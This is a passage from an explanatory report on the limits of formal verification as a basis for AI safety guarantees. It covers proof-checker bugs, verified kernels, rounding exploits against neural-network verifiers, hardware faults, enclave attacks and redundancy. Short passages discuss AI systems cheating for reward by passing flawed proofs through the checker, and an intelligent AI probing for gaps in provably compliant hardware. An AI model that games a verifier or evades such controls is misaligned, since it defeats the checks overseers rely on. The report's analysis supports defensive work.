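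Other failures in 2026 occurred outside the kernel. *Who watches the watchers* describes a memory error in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 up to April. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a short, false proof that uses a mismatch between the logical definition of a text function and its compiled version. For one unusual input, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version gave the whole original. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text equalled a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove anything.

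The kernel had no bug in this case. Lean lets an author prove some steps by running compiled code and accepting the answer, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean records this as an extra axiom, which readers can see by listing the axioms. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem behind it in about three hours and the remaining disagreement within five days.

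### Kernels that come with a proof

More testing could find more bugs but never show that none remained. Breitner concluded that Lean needed a verified checker, meaning one with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Such checkers already existed for other systems. Paulson mentions Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Kumar, who helped write Candle, used the Collatz stunt to publicise a company that relies on Candle.

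Breitner began on 30 July by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran, rather than to prove once that a checker was sound. This would give users a separate reason to trust every accepted proof, even if the checker had bugs. After a few weeks, the checker could handle a large part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but producing the justifications made it too slow for practical use.

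He then returned to the idea of a single proof about the whole checker, which led to con-leche, a checker that Lean's developers shipped in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be read as true statements about sets. No such model can make a contradiction true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one.

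If its assumptions hold, this theorem rules out the kind of programming mistake that caused the Collatz incident. Con-leche is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

However, the theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so a proof of this kind always has to assume something stronger than the logic it is about. The theorem also assumes that the official kernel was right to accept con-leche's proof. But the kernel now has to be right about only that one fixed proof, rather than every proof anyone might submit, so someone who finds a new bug in it can't use that bug to get a false theorem past con-leche.

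The compiler and runtime must also be trusted, because con-leche's theorem is about its source code. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Compiler or runtime faults could then let a false proof past both checkers only if both sets of tools failed on it. De Moura considers it very unlikely that they share a bug. Aeneas itself must describe Rust programs correctly, so con-ron replaces some reliance on Lean's compiler with some reliance on Aeneas.

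Suppose the warehouse engineers' doubt of 0.00001 about the verifier consists of 0.000001 for the logic, 0.000008 for the kernel program and 0.000001 for the compiler and runtime. If con-leche eliminated the doubt about the kernel program and added none, 0.000002 would remain, a fifth of the original. Any further reduction would have to come from the logic or from the compiler and runtime.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

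The new kernels had an important test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for people to read before deciding whether to believe it.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the results of the checks on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not rely on compiled code the way the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. Nanoda accepted the exported proof after about 28 minutes on 80 threads. The latest con-leche, in its verified mode, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads.

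The versions of con-leche and con-ron in Lean's then-current release gave no verdict on the proof because they didn't support one type of definition it used. This didn't violate soundness, which requires only that a checker never accept an invalid proof. Even a checker that never gave a verdict would be sound. A soundness theorem therefore doesn't show that a checker is useful, and developers who extend the checker to handle more proofs must extend the theorem too.

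The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the result. By then, it reported, the checkers that had examined the proof included the official kernel, several independent programs in different languages, and both con-leche and con-ron. It described these last two, the verified checkers, as proven "relative to set theory" never to accept a false proof. That phrase covers the assumption about logic but leaves out the compiler and runtime, so running several programs built with different tools still helped.

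### Verifiers for neural networks

If a neural network sets the warehouse robot's speed, the engineers might want to prove that it never sets a speed above 0.5 metres per second when someone is nearby. Specialised verifiers try to prove such properties for every input in a given range. Many translate the network into a large set of inequalities and search for a solution that would break the rule. If they find none, they report that the network is safe. The same program often runs the search and reports the result, so all of it belongs to the trusted base.

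Many of these verifiers also treat a network as if it used exact arithmetic. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1, the exact answer.

Such differences can decide whether a network is safe. Let s be the result of that sum, and suppose the network commands a speed of 1.4 − s metres per second. In exact arithmetic the speed is 0.4, which obeys the rule, but on a computer that adds in the wrong order it is 1.4, which breaks it.

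Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors could make real verifiers give wrong results. Their paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, concerns image classifiers and the claim that no small change to a given image alters the network's answer. They looked for images on which a verifier could only just confirm this claim, then searched for tiny changes that would alter the answer because of rounding. They found counterexamples to claims that the verifier had reported as proved, on networks for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs. They also constructed a network that made a different kind of verifier give a wrong result.

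One response is to make the verifier account for its own rounding. Interval analysis does this by calculating a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounding them outwards, so that the exact answer lies between them. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this isn't enough, because the deployed network may produce an answer outside those limits. In the example above, a verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1 for both limits of s, which is correct in exact arithmetic but excludes the 0 that the robot's computer produces.

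Szász and his colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of their calculations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave this way by chance, so these results are stronger evidence about networks from an untrusted source than about typical ones. Jia and Rinard found counterexamples on ordinary trained networks, which is more worrying, although they had to search for them.

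Ordinary programming mistakes can also make a verifier unsound. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Xingjian Zhou and colleagues trained networks with known violations that were hard for standard attacks to find. Any verifier that certified such a network as safe was wrong, and the test exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

Researchers have started to give these verifiers something like a kernel. Suppose the network can break the speed rule only if some number x satisfies both x ≥ 3 and 2x ≤ 5. Doubling the first inequality gives 2x ≥ 6, which contradicts the second. The verifier can output the multiplier 2 as a certificate, and a small program can confirm the contradiction without repeating the search. Remi Desmartin and colleagues (2025) built a checker for certificates from the verifier Marabou and proved it correct in the proof assistant Imandra.

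This means the search program no longer has to be trusted, but the certificate still applies to a network in exact arithmetic. To cover the deployed network, engineers could prove that the exact speed never exceeds 0.49 and that rounding never changes it by more than 0.01. The network with the switch would fail this test, because rounding changes its speed by 1 metre per second. Szász and his colleagues argue that guarantees about the deployed calculation are much harder to compute than guarantees about the exact one, so this approach may be practical only for small networks or simple properties.

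### Track records and AI bug-hunters

Verifier soundness is now arguably better assured than specification adequacy or world-model fidelity, at least for proofs checked by a verified kernel. Con-leche has a soundness proof, which isn't possible for the other two premises. People can also easily run several checkers on the same proof.

The opposing view is that AI has made old evidence about checkers much less useful. According to Xena, some people conclude that Lean verification shows little, because more bugs probably exist and AI systems cheat to obtain rewards. The kernel's good record before 2026 came from a period when most users were honest mathematicians with no reason to look for bugs. People and AI systems found the mistakes already in the code once they started searching for them.

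There is little sign so far that AI systems exploit such bugs unprompted. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts designed to give that impression. His account is useful evidence because he is close to the events, but a successful exploit might escape notice. Rechecking old proofs with a verified kernel reduces that worry. For example, Con-leche's check of Mathlib is strong evidence that no false proof had entered the library through a kernel bug.

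*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post from September 2026, records a $256 bet between its two authors, Max and Thomas. Max predicts that within a year an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds a flaw. He argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and adds that some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have been found that way. Thomas also expects AI systems to cheat but thinks the Lean community would notice in time. For instance, if someone rewrites the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and proofs of more than ten million lines are no longer unusual.

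Max could win the bet without the kernel failing, because a subtly wrong theorem statement would also count. The bet is therefore less informative about verifier soundness alone than the kernels' track record.

Verified kernels are a good defense against AI bug-hunters where their theorems apply, because those theorems don't depend on how hard anyone has searched for bugs. The theorems don't cover the compiler and runtime, for which the main evidence is still testing and past experience. AI-assisted review has already found a serious mismatch in that uncovered part, so a good record is weak evidence there too.

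The engineers' doubt of 0.00001 is therefore plausible only for some verifiers. It may be reasonable if their checker is a Lean kernel with a soundness proof and they confirm its verdicts with differently built programs. They have no basis for such a low figure if they use a neural-network verifier that ignores rounding. A doubt of 0.01 would make the verifier as weak a premise as the specification, and anyone who supplied the network could deliberately exploit the rounding errors it ignores.

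## Hardware integrity and the software between proof and chip

Hardware integrity, the fourth premise, depends on much more than the chip. The warehouse robot's checker relies on code that reads the sensors and commands the motors, and on a compiler, an operating system, a processor and memory. An error in any of them can make the robot do something the proof ruled out. The engineers gave this premise a doubt of 0.0001.

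### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The seL4 kernel is among the most thoroughly verified programs in use, and its developers publish a list of what their proofs assume. The list has become shorter since 2009, when they had to trust the compiler. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled machine code matches the kernel's source code, provided that developers use the right compiler settings. Besides the working hardware mentioned earlier, seL4 still lists several assumptions about the layers below:

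- Assembly code: about 340 handwritten lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware directly, are correct.
- Boot code: about 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a consistent initial state.
- Hardware management: the assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and its stored translations of memory addresses.
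- Direct memory access: no device, such as a network card, writes over the kernel's memory on its own.

Suppose the robot runs on seL4 and its camera writes images straight into memory. If the camera's driver supplies the wrong address, an image could overwrite the part of the kernel that keeps the planner from interfering with the checker. seL4's developers therefore say that the drivers for such devices must be verified too.

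Two entries on the list concern gaps in the model rather than unverified code. To show that the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally, the developers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel has to meet, then proved that it meets them. The proof checker can't detect a missing condition. A separate proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the hardware model. This model omits timing, as the developers know, so a secret might still leak to a program through how long an operation takes.

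The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry instead about these assumptions, which are much more likely to cause problems. People who have looked for bugs in other verified software have mostly found the same.

### Where verified software failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

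In one of Verdi's shim bugs, the server's code relied on each network read returning a whole request, but an operating system may deliver a request in pieces. When only part of one arrived, the server treated it as complete and crashed. In Chapar, the network could deliver an update twice, and the server would apply it both times, sometimes replacing newer data with older. In another crash, code generated from a verified function ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover the function's memory use.

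In more than eight months of work, Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. Unverified systems of this kind have many protocol bugs, so the proofs were effective. The study didn't look for bugs in the operating systems, the core of the verifiers or the hardware, so it provides no evidence that those were reliable. But it does show that a few hundred lines of connecting code can cause most of the problems, and code that short is easy to test. Tests aimed at the boundaries between components detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

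Compilers show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point, including CompCert, which comes with a proof that the code it generates behaves like the source program.

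CompCert's silent errors were in its front end, which reads the source code and was then partly unverified. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's compiled code returned false because the front end had treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a very large positive number. Yang and colleagues found five similar bugs. They found no bugs in CompCert's optimiser, although they had found many in the optimisers of other compilers. After the developer extended the verified part of the front end, they tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code.

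They also found two bugs caused by CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so CompCert generated that instruction with −44,432, which doesn't fit. The proof was correct for the processor as described, but no real PowerPC could run that instruction. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected it.

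Later bugs in CompCert and two of its variants were mostly in the last step, which expands instructions and prints them as text. In one variant, this step printed the instruction "nand" as "and", so the program computed the opposite of what it should. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reports that none of the known problems were in the verified parts. It adds that academics often work on removing the need to trust other components, such as the tool that turns CompCert's verified source into a runnable program, where nobody had found a bug that affected the output. Ordinary testing of the printing code would have improved reliability more.

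AI-assisted testing has produced similar results. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a file compression program, and an agent running Claude then attacked it with about 106 million test runs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports no memory errors in the verified code. Besides the fault in Lean's runtime described earlier, the agent found a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory.

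Some verified projects have had more serious problems. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs that counted as verified, among them a wrong constant and a false proof.

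Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, responded to the early criticism in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (February 2026). Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. *Cryspen Series* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, answered with three bugs, two in a mathematical specification and one in a proof. The dispute is partly about what "verified code" includes. A specification error isn't in the program that people run, but a proof that relies on it gives little assurance about that program.

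Bhargavan's figures for an older library, HACL\*, fit the general pattern better. Over nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

These projects differ in size and purpose, and the counts depend on where people looked. But several of the searches targeted verified code and found little or nothing. The warehouse robot's engineers should therefore focus their tests on the code that reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors. An error there in converting millimetres to metres could make a verified speed limit useless.

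### Chips that compute wrong answers

Even when all the software is correct, a chip may return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. Defects in the silicon cause many of the silent data corruption faults, so the same chip goes wrong repeatedly.

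Companies that train large AI models have measured how often this happens:

- Meta counted six cases in 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the work in AI, according to *Silent data corruption*, an online reference page. That is one case every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.
- ByteDance found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, as Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, report. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days.
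- Google sees a case every one or two weeks in clusters of its own AI chips, according to Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*.

A defective chip can work correctly for weeks between errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours for processors already known to be defective, or about one every 51 days. For defective machine-learning chips, the median was 916,000, or about one every 45 days.

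This makes defective chips hard to find. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and report that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. When engineers repeated the calculation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use, apparently because the circuits had worn.

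Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to detect and repair flipped ones. This doesn't help if the arithmetic circuits produce the wrong number, since the memory then preserves that wrong number. In the earlier example, a single flipped bit turned 400 into 1,424, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a GPU, found that most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. Engineers who test a robot's software only against single flips will therefore miss most of these errors.

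If the robot's computer had Meta's fault rate, the engineers' doubt about hardware would be 0.001, ten times their estimate. The sum of the four doubts would rise only from 0.06011 to 0.06101, so the world model would still be by far the weakest premise. Meta's figure comes from heavily used data-centre chips, so it may not apply to a small computer in a robot.

The result is very different for a system that needs thousands of chips. With 10,000 chips and an independent 0.001 chance of a fault in each, the probability that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 0.99995. A guarantee that assumed every chip was sound would almost certainly have a false premise. The designers would have to assume something weaker, for instance that the system detects wrong results or tolerates a few of them.

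The timing of a fault also matters. A GPU error during training may make a neural network worse, but it does not affect a later proof about the finished network, because the proof concerns the network as it is. Errors matter more during the check, when they could turn a rejection into an approval, and in operation, when they could change a command after approval. An accidental error is unlikely to have either of these effects, but an attacker could aim for them.

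### Deliberate faults and broken enclaves

*GPUHammer*, a 2025 paper from the University of Toronto, showed that an attacker could flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The attack produced eight flips, and just one could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A random flip in a large neural network usually does far less damage. NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error correction.

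Other attacks target trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which are areas of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. An enclave can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. This could support a safety guarantee by letting a regulator check remotely that a data centre was running the verified program. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked using such hardware to protect AI systems fourth in importance among possible security measures, and formal verification of security properties ninth.

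Two results from 2025 weaken the case for relying on enclaves. *TEE.fail* extracted secret signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with such keys can forge attestations, including ones for NVIDIA GPUs. *Battering RAM* defeated Intel and AMD enclaves with a device that cost about $50. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, and the manufacturers say their enclaves aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears only remote attackers, but it is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to check on the data centre's owner, because the owner has physical access to the machines.

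The software that supports these checks is another source of doubt. *TrustMee* (2026) points out that existing attestation checkers depend on large libraries written in languages prone to memory errors, and that a flaw in the code for one type of enclave can compromise the checks for all the others. *Mjolnir* (2026) identifies 34 security bugs in the March 2026 release of the core firmware for Caliptra, a component that data-centre chips use to confirm that they started with the right software. Developers had fixed all 34 by late October. The firmware has only about 37,000 lines and its whole purpose is security, so more ordinary firmware may well be worse.

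### The VIPER dispute

People have argued since the 1980s about what it means to call a chip "verified". The British Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and the chip's promoters advertised it as formally proved. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge had used a proof assistant to relate an abstract description of the processor to a more detailed one, but this work didn't reach the level of individual circuits. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 for misrepresenting the design. The company went out of business before the trial, so no court decided what counts as a proof.

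Part of the dispute was about how far down into the design the proof went, and a longer proof could have settled that. But Cohn had also warned that nobody can prove anything about a physical device, only about a description of it. *Trust Relationship Modeling for Software Assurance* (Burke, Hurd and colleagues, 2010) treats the controversy as a category mistake of this kind, confusing the device with its description. Even if every part of VIPER's design had been verified, a voltage spike could still have made a particular chip fail.

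### Joining proofs end to end

Since many failures occur where verified and unverified parts meet, one remedy is to prove things about both sides and join the proofs. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues did this in *VeriPhy* (2018), which turns a verified model of a moving machine into machine code. The method fits the warehouse robot well, and it has several steps:

1. Engineers write a model of the controller and of the robot's motion, and prove that the modelled robot is safe.
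2. ModelPlex, the method described earlier, derives formulas that check the controller's commands and the robot's measured motion against the model.
3. VeriPhy builds a program around these checks. If the main controller's command fails its check, the program uses a safe fallback command instead.
4. VeriPhy replaces the exact arithmetic of the model with arithmetic on lower and upper bounds, which a computer can do with whole numbers.
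5. CakeML, a verified compiler, turns the program into machine code.

Each step has a proof that it preserves the safety result. The fourth step deals with rounding, which caused false verdicts in the neural-network verifiers discussed earlier. Suppose a check requires a speed of at most 0.5 metres per second. If the computer works out that the speed is between 0.47 and 0.49, the check passes. If the bounds are 0.49 and 0.51, the speed might be over the limit, so the check fails and the fallback takes over. The program sometimes brakes unnecessarily, but rounding can't make it accept a speed above the limit.

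The engineers no longer have to trust a programmer to translate the model correctly or a compiler to preserve its meaning. They still have to trust the operating system, the processor, and the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors. The robot also has to move as the model predicts. VeriPhy's checks can detect when it doesn't, but as with the wet floor, they may do so too late.

Other researchers have extended such proofs down into the processor. In 2021 Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues proved a single theorem about a small system that switches a light on and off in response to network messages. The theorem covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and the processor design. Because the proof includes the drivers, it rules out mismatches like those in Verdi, where the network code did not behave as the program required.

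Joining a compiler proof to a processor proof also guards against errors in their shared description of what each processor instruction does. If the compiler proof relies on a wrong description, as CompCert's did for the PowerPC, the compiler may produce bad code. The processor proof shows that the processor's design meets the same description, so it fails if the description allows an instruction that the processor can't execute. Once both proofs succeed, nobody has to check the description by hand, because the final theorem relates the program directly to the processor's design.

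*Granite* (2026), a method for verifying processors, illustrates the effect on the trusted base. The processor proof on its own relies on about 700 lines that describe what the instructions do and what information they may leak. If engineers join it to a proof about the software, they no longer have to trust those lines. The processor's detailed circuit design is already outside the trusted base because the processor proof covers it. The trusted base still includes the models of memory and the outside world, the definition of what an attacker can observe, the proof checker's kernel, and the program that prints the design in Verilog, the language that chip-making tools read. That program deserves careful testing because CompCert had most of its later bugs in a similar printing step.

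However long the chain of proofs becomes, its two ends stay in the trusted base. Someone has to judge whether the final theorem states what people want. Even with a perfect chain from the speed rule to the processor, the robot could still drop a crate on someone's foot. The chip also has to behave like its design. A worn circuit in a ByteDance GPU would have caused the same wrong answers even if the GPU's design had been fully verified. The systems covered by these joined proofs are also far simpler than such a GPU.

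### Provably compliant hardware

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose extending proofs further into the physical world through provably compliant hardware, devices that act only when they have a proof that the action meets a formal specification. For example, the warehouse robot's motors could contain a secure chip that ignored any command without a valid proof that it obeyed the speed rule, and AI chips could run only programs that came with the required proof. The hardware would detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys, after which it could no longer authorise anything.

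Their main argument is that proofs constrain even an AI system far more intelligent than people, because it still cannot prove a false theorem or do what is physically impossible. This is an important advantage over safeguards that rely on outwitting the system.

The main objection, from VIPER, is that the proof concerns a description of the hardware, and an intelligent adversary would look for ways in which the real hardware differs from that description. Andrew Dickson's version is that nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Designers could prove that a chip erases its keys whenever its tamper sensor sends a signal, but to prove that the sensor detects every possible way of getting in, they would need a complete model of the ways to get in. The enclave attacks succeeded against products from experienced manufacturers by using a kind of access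 the manufacturers had chosen not to defend against.

The objection refutes the claim that such hardware could be safe without any physical assumptions, but compliant hardware could still be much harder to attack than existing hardware. That would do little to protect the warehouse robot while an attacker could pour water on the floor. It would help far more in a guarded data centre, where the owner may be the attacker and tampering with the chips may be the easiest way to defeat the guarantee.

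## Shared causes and redundant checks

The warehouse engineers assigned a separate doubt to each of the four premises, as if they were independent. But people often write a specification and a world model at the same time and from the same information, so one mistake, which engineers call a common cause, can make both premises false.

Suppose the engineers believe that the robot, which weighs 100 kilograms, never carries more than another 100, because the manager who showed them round mentioned only light crates. In fact it sometimes carries 300 kilograms of machine parts, which raises the total from 200 to 400. The brakes apply a fixed force, so the deceleration falls from 2 metres per second squared to 1, and the world model is wrong. The specification is inadequate too. The engineers chose the limit of 0.5 metres per second because a lightly loaded robot would only bruise someone at that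 speed, but a robot with twice the mass hits with twice the energy at the same speed.

The same mistake would spoil many of their checks. Their simulation would contain only light crates, and a colleague who checked the speed rule against the manager's account would approve the rule. A monitor that measured the robot's braking would detect the lower deceleration, because it gets its information from the robot, not the manager. But it wouldn't show that the speed limit was too high.

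### When an AI model misreads the task

An AI model that writes both a program and its specification can put the same misunderstanding into each, and the proof will still succeed. This may be one reason why the model Ma and colleagues tested on real software bugs did no better when it wrote its own specifications. For the bugs it didn't fix, 92% of its specifications failed an audit, compared with 51% for the bugs it fixed. A shared misunderstanding would produce this pattern, but so would bugs that are hard both to write specifications for and to fix.

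In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed AI models 1,403 programs that people had written for programming contests, each with its plain-English requirement, before asking for a formal specification. Of these programs, 903 were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell the models whether a given program was correct. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification. Some wrong programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the model had copied the program's behaviour into it. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem.

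Withholding the original requirement from a reviewer can help catch errors in a formal specification. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a tool in which one AI model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. Suppose the requirement is to sort a list, but the specification only requires the output to be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. A reviewer who knew the requirement might assume that the specification also required the original items to be kept, but a model that had seen only the specification couldn't make that mistake. The tool can't find a harm that the requirement omits. If the warehouse requirement doesn't mention heavy loads, a specification that also omits them will match it.

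### How overlap changes the arithmetic

By the Fréchet bounds, the chance that at least one premise is false is lowest when failures coincide. If the specification is false only when the world model is also false, the chance that at least one of them is false is 0.05, the larger of their individual chances of being false.

Common causes are still bad news. The calculation holds the individual doubts fixed, but engineers who discover a possible common cause usually have a reason to raise those doubts. If there is a 2% chance that they misunderstood the loads, and the misunderstanding would make the specification inadequate, their doubt about the specification can't be as low as 0.01.

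Overlap is also harmful when one thing is supposed to back up another. Two reviewers let a bad world model through only if both miss the problem. If each independently misses 5% of bad models, 0.25% get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 5% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. If the individual failure rates stay fixed, any overlap that lowers the chance of at least one failure raises the chance of both failing by the same amount.

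### The promise of independent versions

Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for redundancy. If two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, their combined failure rate is at most 1/n². They suggest using this for a self-driving car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor, or for a group of AI models that look for malicious inputs.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Each sensor misses a person once in 1,000 occasions. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the person once in a million occasions. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses are due to dust that blinds both at once, they will fail together about once in 10,000 occasions, or 100 times as often.

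Software engineers hoped for a similar benefit from N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the computer takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

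Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. But a shared fault doesn't always cause shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. This caused at least 71 failures in each program, but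 more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. One explanation they suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately. Their result shows that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but they studied only one fairly small problem and did not conclude that the method was useless.

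AI coding agents have the same weakness. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents from several companies, using three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them.

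Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the majority answer was wrong on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. However, more than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and voting easily removes the errors of a single bad program. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups were still wrong on 419 inputs.

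Using different AI models makes failures more independent than changing the prompt or the programming language does. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them small or now outdated, on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five, the share was only 24%. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as values at the edge of the permitted range, where a redundant check would be most useful.

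Testing can reveal that two programs fail together, but it is much harder to show that they almost never do. As with errors in a world model, showing that joint failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption that extremely reliable programs fail independently, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to take it for granted.

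### A backup that may be perfect

Two programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their developers have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each program fails on a random 10% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program fails once in 1,000 situations. Both fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000, whereas multiplying their individual rates would predict once in a million.

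*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids this difficulty by pairing an ordinary program with a much simpler backup. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

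Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. Let p_A be the probability that the main channel fails when needed, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. A system failure requires both. The backup either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the situation, so if p_A and p_B are known, learning that the backup is imperfect gives no information about whether the main channel will fail this time. Engineers can therefore multiply the two probabilities:

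P(system fails when needed) ≤ p_A × p_B

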